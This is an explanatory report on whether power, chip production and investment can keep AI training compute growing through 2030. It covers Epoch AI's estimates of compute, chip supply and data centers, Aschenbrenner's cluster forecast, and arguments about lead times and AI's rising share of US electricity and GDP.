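# Can power and chip production keep AI compute growing, and does AI speed up its own supply?

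## What AI compute is and how fast it is growing

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the hundreds of thousands in data centers that can each draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

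Growth at that pace needs ever more chips, memory, electricity and money, and forecasters disagree about how long it can last. Some expect industry to keep supplying it through 2030, while others expect a shortage of power, chips or capital to slow it down. AI might also increase its own supply of compute by helping to design chips and build factories and power plants. Some researchers think better algorithms will matter more than extra hardware. Part of the disagreement arises because figures for "AI compute" measure different things. They may cover one training run, one company or the whole world, and may count either the chips already in place or new sales.

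### Units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip makers give a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes.

AI compute is usually measured against the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022 that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used…* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and an Amazon Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one.

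This conversion counts only arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, and those speeds can matter as much as arithmetic for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 finding that, on an index that includes these speeds, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### From wafer to data center

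Grunewald and Phenicie describe the steps of production in *How AI Chips Are Made*. A chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 30 centimeters across. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints circuits onto the whole wafer at once, layer by layer, by shining ultraviolet light through a patterned mask and etching the exposed material. Another plant cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies and tests them, and those that pass are the processors.

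A fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data if its memory is slow or far away. The next step, advanced packaging, therefore joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single unit. That unit goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack. According to Epoch AI, a data center also needs network switches, ordinary processors, storage, cooling, power delivery and a building. Finally, it needs a supply of electricity.

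Few companies can do the hardest of these jobs. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Total output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers, so extra processors can't make up for a shortage of memory. Finished chips also go unused until they have a power connection.

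An H100 chip has a rated power of 700 watts, and newer chips draw 1,000 watts or more. Epoch AI estimates that a whole AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity.

### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the run that produces a released model. Experimental compute goes into research runs that do not themselves produce one, such as small-scale tests of a new algorithm. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or for the developer's own research.

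Final training runs attract the most attention but account for a small part of compute spending. Press reports on OpenAI's finances put its 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which brings research compute to $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) compute to $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs behind that year's models cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total. GPT-4.5, the largest, accounted for about $400 million of that, based on the middle of Epoch AI's assumed ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

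About 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went mostly to experiments, but also to models that OpenAI never released and to generating artificial training data. This estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended and on a guess about accounting. Two smaller Chinese developers disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026, and their figures give the estimate some support. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the share spent on final runs at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

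These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than a long, well-prepared training run does, so final runs probably account for somewhat more than 10% of the operations performed. A developer could still make its next training run several times larger without acquiring more chips, if it is willing to take compute from its researchers or customers. Customers' share of compute has been growing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between R&D and inference. In 2024, R&D had taken nearly three-quarters of the spending.

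### The factors of growth

The total compute of a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the running time, times the utilization (the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves). Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of the first three factors for the most compute-intensive models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed per chip 1.41-fold and the running time 1.53-fold, which multiply to about 3.6-fold. Training compute measured directly grew 4.17-fold a year; the figures differ because the data for each factor cover different models. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Utilization rose too slowly, and in too few documented cases, to change these figures much.

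The growth in running time cannot last long. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that, past a certain run length, a developer does better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that this length is about nine months and expects the largest runs to reach it around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If the number of chips per run and their speed then kept growing at their historical pace, training compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year. To keep the old rate, the number of chips per run would have to grow faster. Longer runs do not add to the world supply of compute, which can grow only through more chips or faster ones.

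Electricity demand follows from a simple division:

growth of power = growth of compute ÷ growth of energy efficiency

Leading chips perform about 40% more operations per watt each year. If compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, power demand grows about 1.8-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.4). If compute grows 3.3-fold, power demand grows about 2.4-fold. Power demand would stay flat only if compute grew about 1.4-fold a year.

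OpenAI's figures illustrate the rule. The company disclosed data center capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Power roughly tripled each year, while Epoch AI estimates that compute quadrupled. These figures don't test the rule independently, because Epoch AI derived the compute from the power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies a similar gain in efficiency.

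The number of operations AI chips perform per watt and per dollar has improved at about the same rate, so each dollar of chips has needed a roughly constant number of watts. When spending on chips doubles, the power they need roughly doubles too.

### A 1.1-gigawatt site

Amazon's data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, shows how the units relate to each other. Epoch AI lists it at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 GW and $35 billion in capital costs. It uses about a million Trainium2 chips, each rated at 500 watts, for a total of about 0.5 GW. Doubling that to account for the rest of the facility gives about 1 GW, close to the listed figure.

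Suppose Anthropic devoted the whole site to one training run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per H100-equivalent and 40% utilization:

700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2×10²⁷ FLOP

Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The hypothetical run would use about four times as much, and the site could repeat Grok 4's training in three weeks. Grok 4 is the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings. However, developers have revealed little since early 2025 about how they train closed models, and larger runs have very probably taken place.

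Two of the inputs may be off, in opposite directions. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 15% to 35% for the Chinese developers' main training runs, which would lower the total here to between 0.8 and 1.9×10²⁷ FLOP. The figure of 10¹⁵ is for 16-bit numbers, and chips run roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer that could train at the lower precision throughout might get nearly double the compute.

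If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in July 2025, it reaches 2×10²⁷ FLOP around June 2026. New Carlisle reached its 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's list of sites, and was then the largest AI data center in the world, though SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it. A 90-day run using the whole site from the day it reached that size would have finished roughly on trend. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, and some would need to for the trend to continue.

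### How fast the world total is growing

Epoch AI published two estimates in 2026 of how fast the world's AI compute is growing, and they look inconsistent. The January estimate was 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a doubling every seven months. The October estimate was 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months.

Both estimates measure the compute of the chips sold each quarter, but the January trend line begins in 2022 and the October one in 2024. Only the January estimate therefore includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia's sales rose from about 77,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 450,000 a year later. The January estimate's 90% confidence interval, 2.7 to 4.1, excludes the October figure of 2.5, but the interval assumes a single steady trend. The October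 figure is the better guide for a forecast from today, since the move from a niche product to a mass market happened only once.

If quarterly additions grew 3.3-fold a year, they would be nearly 120 times as large after four years. At 2.5-fold a year, they would be about 40 times as large.

It is harder to tell whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some sign of further slowing since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. However, later shipments of Google's TPU chips through its partner Broadcom doubled in compute between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

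The installed stock of AI compute can grow at a different rate from annual additions. When additions grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock grows at that rate too, but after a surge its growth rate takes time to settle. In 2025 the stock tripled, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth should gradually slow towards the same rate.

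The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 GW. By May, Epoch AI put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The January data were incomplete for the last quarter of 2025 and included Nvidia's sales only to late October. The 10 GW is roughly the sum of the chips' own power ratings, so the data centers housing them would need about 20 GW. This is consistent with Epoch AI's description of the total as tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

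All these totals are estimated indirectly, because most designers do not disclose how many chips they sell (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). For Nvidia and AMD, the paper divides reported revenue by estimated prices. It uses Broadcom's revenue to estimate Google's chips and the size of known data centers to estimate Amazon's. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates, which ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025. Nvidia supplies most of the world's compute and has disclosed the most about its sales, so the world total is more certain than the estimates for some individual designers.

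### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (owners of the largest data center fleets), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* is that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Google and Meta use much of theirs for cloud customers or for ranking posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's estimates of what five leading developers had at their disposal in December 2025, for research, training and inference together, are these:

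| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this was 20% to 30% of the world's operational AI compute, assuming a total of 16 million H100-equivalents if installation lags sales by one quarter and 12 million if it lags by two. The rest served other AI developers, openly published models, recommendation systems, and image, video and scientific models.

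A developer with a small share of the world's AI compute can grow faster than the total supply for a time by taking compute that would have gone to others. For example, OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which increased Anthropic's compute without adding to the world's supply.

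Epoch AI illustrates the limit with a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the October estimate, they would reach 80% in three years. Once they held 80%, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the total, so for them to quadruple it again in a year, the whole industry's compute would have to come close to quadrupling too.

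## The view that compute can keep growing through 2030

People who expect the growth to continue argue that chips, power plants and data centers are industrial goods, and that industry can make more of them if buyers pay enough and order early enough. Epoch AI made the most detailed case for this view in August 2024, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* Epoch examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year and concluded that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), which in turn took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 (2019).

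### Four constraints

Epoch AI considered four possible limits: electric power, chips, training data and latency (the unavoidable delays in a training computation). For each one, it estimated what a single developer could obtain by 2030 and calculated the largest training run that amount would support. Most of the inputs were uncertain, so it gave them ranges, simulated many combinations and reported the middle 80% of the results.

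| Constraint | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | at most about nine months | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with about 4×10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected the chips of 2030 to be four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24 (4 × 2 × 3), so power would rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts.

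One developer might be able to get 6 GW. Epoch AI projected that US data center capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest developer held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run could draw about 8 GW. A single campus probably couldn't supply that much, so the developer would have to spread the run over several sites. The sites would need to exchange results after every batch of data. A signal can travel twice around a fiber loop linking the main US data center hubs in about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough.

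Chip supply looked less limiting. The run would need about 16 million H100-equivalents for six months, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization. Epoch AI's median estimate was that 100 million could be available for one run, enough for 9×10²⁹ FLOP. Advanced packaging and HBM limited chip output in 2024, and Epoch AI projected growth of 30% to 100% a year based on manufacturers' expansion plans.

The data estimate is the least certain. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 30 times as many as the largest training set known at the time. Epoch AI applied the Chinchilla rule, under which a developer gets the most from its compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter (a number that the model learns). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the whole indexed web would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters and a run of about 8×10²⁸ FLOP.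 A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens under the same rule. Images and video might supply the missing 300 trillion if they prove as useful as text. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which AI models generate, because the evidence on it was mixed.

Epoch AI concluded that power would limit growth first and chips second. The figure of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is a projection of the existing trend, not an upper limit. The largest training runs in 2024 used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by about 4,000. The analysis checked whether the constraints would allow that growth.

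Power is a tighter constraint than the conclusion suggests. On a logarithmic scale, 2×10²⁹ lies in the middle of the range for training spread across several sites, so the power estimate alone gives roughly even odds that the run is possible. However, Epoch AI was deliberately cautious and assumed no expansion beyond what utilities and independent analysts already forecast. It calculated that power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips, so a developer that planned three to five years ahead could afford new power plants.

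### The latency limit

Adding chips cannot shorten a training run indefinitely, because some steps have to wait for others. The training program processes data in batches, and it must adjust the model's parameters after each batch before starting the next. Within a batch, the data passes through the model's layers in order, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out the corrections. Each layer performs four matrix multiplications in a row per pass, or eight in total.

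Each multiplication has a minimum duration, however many chips share the work. Epoch AI put it at 4.5 microseconds for the operation itself plus 9.2 to combine the results from eight chips in one server. Eight multiplications at 13.7 microseconds each make 110 microseconds per layer. The shortest possible training time is then:

training time = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

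Larger models have more layers, and under the Chinchilla rule they also need more data and therefore more batches. Epoch AI assumed that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, that each batch holds 60 million tokens (the rumored figure for GPT-4) and that the delay is 120 microseconds per layer. Under these assumptions, the largest model that could finish training in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters. It would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough for roughly 850 layers. The run would take 6×10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the target for 2030.

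In practice the delay would be longer, because a very large run has to split each multiplication across many servers, and messages travel more slowly between servers than within one. Epoch AI calculated a delay of 400 microseconds per layer for a cluster of 300 million H100s, which lowers the limit to 7×10³⁰ FLOP.

Larger batches would raise the limit, because a training run would need fewer of them. But beyond a certain "critical batch size", adding data to a batch barely improves the adjustment that follows. It is uncertain how this size changes as models get larger. If it grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjectured in 2024, the limit is about ten times higher. The final range, 3×10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, accounts for that growth. Latency is therefore very unlikely to stop a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, but at fivefold growth a year, training runs would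 reach the lower end of the range less than two years later.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in 2024. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he started from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and assumed that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years.

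| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster would draw more than 20% of current US electricity production. It would have about six times as many chips as Epoch AI's run needs but draw about 17 times the power. The rest of the difference in power comes from efficiency, because Aschenbrenner assumed that each H100-equivalent would draw one kilowatt in every year. He expected total investment in AI to grow more slowly than the largest cluster, doubling each year from about $150 billion in 2024 to $8 trillion in 2030.

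Aschenbrenner thought power would be the main obstacle and that the United States could overcome it with natural gas. By his calculation, a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in under a year, and about $100 billion of gas-fired power plants. He blamed permitting rules and climate commitments for making it hard to build fast. He thought TSMC would have to build dozens of new fabs, at about $20 billion each, to supply the chips. He argued that each tenfold increase in AI investment had so far paid for itself, and pointed out that private investors in British railways had spent about 40% of the country's annual GDP over the 1840s.

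These are reasons to think each input can be obtained. Aschenbrenner called the numbers rough, and he gave no probability that all the inputs would arrive on schedule.

### How the forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 were close. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put that site at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 946 megawatts and $35.8 billion in August, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) raised the compute figure to 1.5 million in November. The match is slightly weaker than these numbers suggest, because he was describing a training cluster and SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

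His figure for 2028 depends on how fast single sites grow. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity of the largest site at the time had risen from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The fitted trend since August 2024 is a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. It is based on only ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied them within their margins of error, the annual rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

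Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028, should bring the size of the largest site back to its trend. These are plans, and Epoch AI noted that new sites are more likely to run late than early. It reviewed every known site that might become the largest and concluded that growth was unlikely to exceed the trend through 2028. Hyperion would have little more than a third of the 10 million that Aschenbrenner forecast for 2028. If the trend continued from there, a single site would reach 10 million around the end of 2028 and 16 million, the size of Epoch AI's 2030 run, in spring 2029.

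Epoch AI's 2024 projection of the power available for AI now looks too low. It had US AI data centers growing from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, which implies 6 or 7 GW at the end of 2025. All the AI chips sold by then needed about 20 GW, and the 72% in the US needed about 14 GW, less the power for any chips not yet installed.

Projected power demand has also risen. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, extrapolated growth of four- to fivefold a year to a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. That is half the 2024 figure, a difference of about six months' growth at this pace. The run would draw about 10 GW on a cluster costing around $200 billion. One reason the power figure is higher is that developers may not lengthen their runs as much as Epoch AI had assumed. *AI in 2030* cited reports that training runs for leading models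 had settled at around two months, although the trend Epoch AI measured was still upward. Without the threefold increase in length, the 6 GW in the 2024 calculation becomes 17 GW.

Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the power industry, estimated in 2025 that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. The lower end assumes that power keeps growing at its historical rate of 2.2-fold a year. The upper end assumes 2.9-fold growth a year, which is roughly what compute would need to grow four- to fivefold a year if efficiency improves by 40% a year and runs lengthen by 10% to 20% a year. These figures forecast demand; Epoch AI and EPRI did not model the limits on supply in detail, and they warned that the upper end in particular might not be feasible.

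*AI in 2030* presented data as less of a concern than the 2024 analysis had. It said developers might use up the public stock of human-written text before 2027, but they could train on model-generated solutions to problems with checkable answers. It named investment as the largest uncertainty.

### The growth still needed

A training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's, which is still the largest known run according to Epoch AI. Reaching that size by the start of 2030 would require training compute to grow 3.8-fold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025 (400 to the power of 1/4.5). Reaching it by the end of 2030 would require 3.0-fold growth a year.

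Training compute has grown at a measured rate of fivefold a year (90% interval, four- to sixfold), which meets the requirement. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029. Growth could slow somewhat and still be sufficient. If it dropped to 2.4-fold a year in mid-2027, when runs may stop getting longer, the largest run would reach about 1.1×10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030 and 2.7×10²⁹ by the end of that year.

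Hardware supply is growing more slowly than training runs. The record for compute at a single site grows 3.3-fold a year, which is enough for the end of 2030 but not for the beginning of that year. The compute of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest run would have to take a rising share of the world's compute. *AI in 2030* put that share at about 2.5%. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year and runs stayed the same length, the share would have to rise to between 6% and 16%. One developer could plausibly manage that, since OpenAI already has around a tenth of the world's AI compute, but the run would take up much of the developer's capacity for months.

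Little public data supports the fivefold trend after Grok 4, either. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guessed that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain (the first and usually largest stage of training), roughly half the trend's value for mid-2026. Nesov expected 2×10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and did not expect 2.2×10²⁹ until 2031. By then, developers would have about a fifteenth of the ideal amount of data for that scale, so the extra compute would also improve models less.

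### Feasible and likely

In the 2024 analysis, "feasible" meant that none of the four constraints would prevent the run. Epoch AI left open whether any company would pay for it. *AI in 2030* made the stronger claim that current trends would most likely continue. It argued that the growth in training compute had lasted since 2010, that companies were already spending in line with the trend through 2028, and that developers' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year. This is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but it assumes that developers will keep choosing to make their largest runs larger.

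OpenAI released GPT-5 after GPT-4.5 but used less compute for its final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to market pressure, since a larger run would have delayed the release. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2025 was still 80% higher than in 2024, at about $9 billion. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that developers were running many experiments to find the best training methods before committing to an expensive run. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

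Epoch AI's 2024 power estimate assumed that a developer would be willing to concentrate its compute, and that one run could use 26% of US AI data center capacity. That is about ten times the share of world capacity that the largest runs were using in 2025. The faster growth in total supply makes up for part of the difference, and a developer could make up for more by moving chips away from experiments and customers. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a developer that lacked the sites would have to commit to them by about the beginning of 2028 to start a six-month run on 16 million H100-equivalents in January 2030.

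## The view that growth will slow

Growth could slow without any input running out. One argument is that larger clusters depend on assets that take longer to build, so each expansion takes more time than the last. Another is that AI's electricity use and spending are growing much faster than the economy, which can't continue once they make up a large part of it. OpenAI's spending projections also point to slower growth near the end of the decade.

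### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made the case from lead times in 2025. They define lead time as the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it. A developer that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within days. One that needs hundreds of thousands often has to wait for a new data center, and beyond that scale it also needs new power plants and chip factories. Edelman and Ho estimated the wait at each level of investment:

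| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

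The fab estimates combine several delays. Upgrading a fab means waiting 12 to 18 months for ASML to deliver its machines, then installing them and learning to make chips with few defects. A new fab takes about three years to build, and permits and preparation can add more time. From the whole table, Edelman and Ho concluded that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

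Long construction times would matter less if investors paid for several expansions at once, but Edelman and Ho think they won't, because the costs are enormous and the returns uncertain. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a cluster a thousand times larger would cost around $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for one expansion, see how much revenue it brings in and then decide on the next, so longer construction times delay each decision.

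Investors seem to respond to results. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion for two months in late 2026, and that the target for its latest funding round fell from $30 billion to $20 billion.

Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expected it around 2035.

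A simple model gives the same date. Suppose the stock takes one year to grow 2.2-fold when it stands at $15 billion, and every tenfold increase in the stock adds a year to that time. At $150 billion, the same expansion takes two years, so the stock grows about 1.5-fold a year. Near $1 trillion, which the stock reaches after about ten years, the expansion takes almost three years, and growth falls to 1.3-fold a year. These rates are in dollars. Because each dollar buys about 40% more computing power every year, compute would grow about 3.1-fold a year at the start and 1.9-fold at the end.

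The result depends heavily on how fast lead times rise. Edelman and Ho say the increase might be only four months per tenfold expansion, which in this model brings the trillion-dollar cluster forward to 2032. The estimate of a full year also relies on the last row of the table. Up to $30 billion, lead times rise by only about nine months per tenfold expansion. New fabs account for the steeper rise after that, but they serve the whole industry, and a manufacturer can start building one before any particular developer orders chips.

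Edelman and Ho's argument applies to a developer's total compute. They expected that training compute could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used a larger share of their total compute for training.

### Building faster and ordering earlier

Builders have sometimes beaten these lead times by a wide margin. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while Edelman and Ho put the typical time for a project of that size at about two years. In 2025, they cited a completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 GW, but the current plan is for January 2028.

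Developers can also build many sites at once and open each one in phases. This shortens the wait for the first chips more than for the last. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a data center in Georgia for which it will contract 3.2 GW of power. According to *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出* (Qin, 2026), the power will arrive in stages between 2028 and 2032, two to six years after the announcement.

The most important reply is that companies can order before they see results. In the example above, the lead time rises by about 1.8 years as OpenAI's stock grows from $15 billion to $1 trillion. If OpenAI kept its original order schedule and each order took longer to arrive, it would reach $1 trillion around 2032. If it placed each order earlier to offset the extra delay, it could still get there around 2030. The 2035 date holds only if investors wait for the results of each expansion before paying for the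 next.

OpenAI has ordered computing capacity far ahead. Bao and Zhang, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, report that its contracts with Oracle cover 6 GW of data center capacity, most of it still in development. Yang (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, reports that an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein totaled the company's disclosed compute deals at $614 billion through 2030. Other customers are also ordering ahead. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that the cloud company CoreWeave said in November 2026 that it was "largely sold out through 2027".

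These orders are less binding than their size suggests. OpenAI incurs the costs gradually as the data centers open, and Bernstein's analyst warned that delays and cancellations could reduce the total. Investors can therefore still react to disappointing results, although by then the cloud companies may have borrowed and built because of the contracts.

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, without the predicted slowdown. Edelman and Ho's argument is stronger for the years after 2028, when further growth will depend more on fabs and power plants that nobody has started building.

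### Shares of electricity and output

Anything that grows faster than the economy takes up a rising share of it, and the share cannot pass 100%. In practice growth has to slow well before that. The time left before AI reaches a given share is:

years left = ln(limit ÷ current share) ÷ ln(growth of AI ÷ growth of the total)

Both growth rates in the formula are annual multiples, such as 1.8 for AI and 1.045 for the economy. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the limit delays reaching it by little more than a year at these rates.

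American power plants generate about 500 GW on average, so the 14 GW needed for the country's AI chips at the end of 2025 was about 3% of the total. Compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, which raises that power demand about 1.8-fold a year.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure (capex) of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projects more than $800 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), which is roughly $32 trillion. Capex would double in that year, but 1.8-fold growth would be enough to sustain the same growth in compute, because spending and power needs grow roughly in step. The table therefore extends both spending and power at 1.8-fold a year, and assumes that GDP grows 4.5% a year, including inflation.

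| Year | US AI power at year end | Share of current US generation | Capex of the five companies | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 GW | 5% | $0.8 trillion | 2.5% |
| 2027 | 45 GW | 9% | $1.4 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | 82 GW | 16% | $2.6 trillion | 7% |
| 2029 | 147 GW | 29% | $4.7 trillion | 13% |
| 2030 | 265 GW | 53% | $8.4 trillion | 22% |
| 2031 | 476 GW | 95% | $15.1 trillion | 38% |

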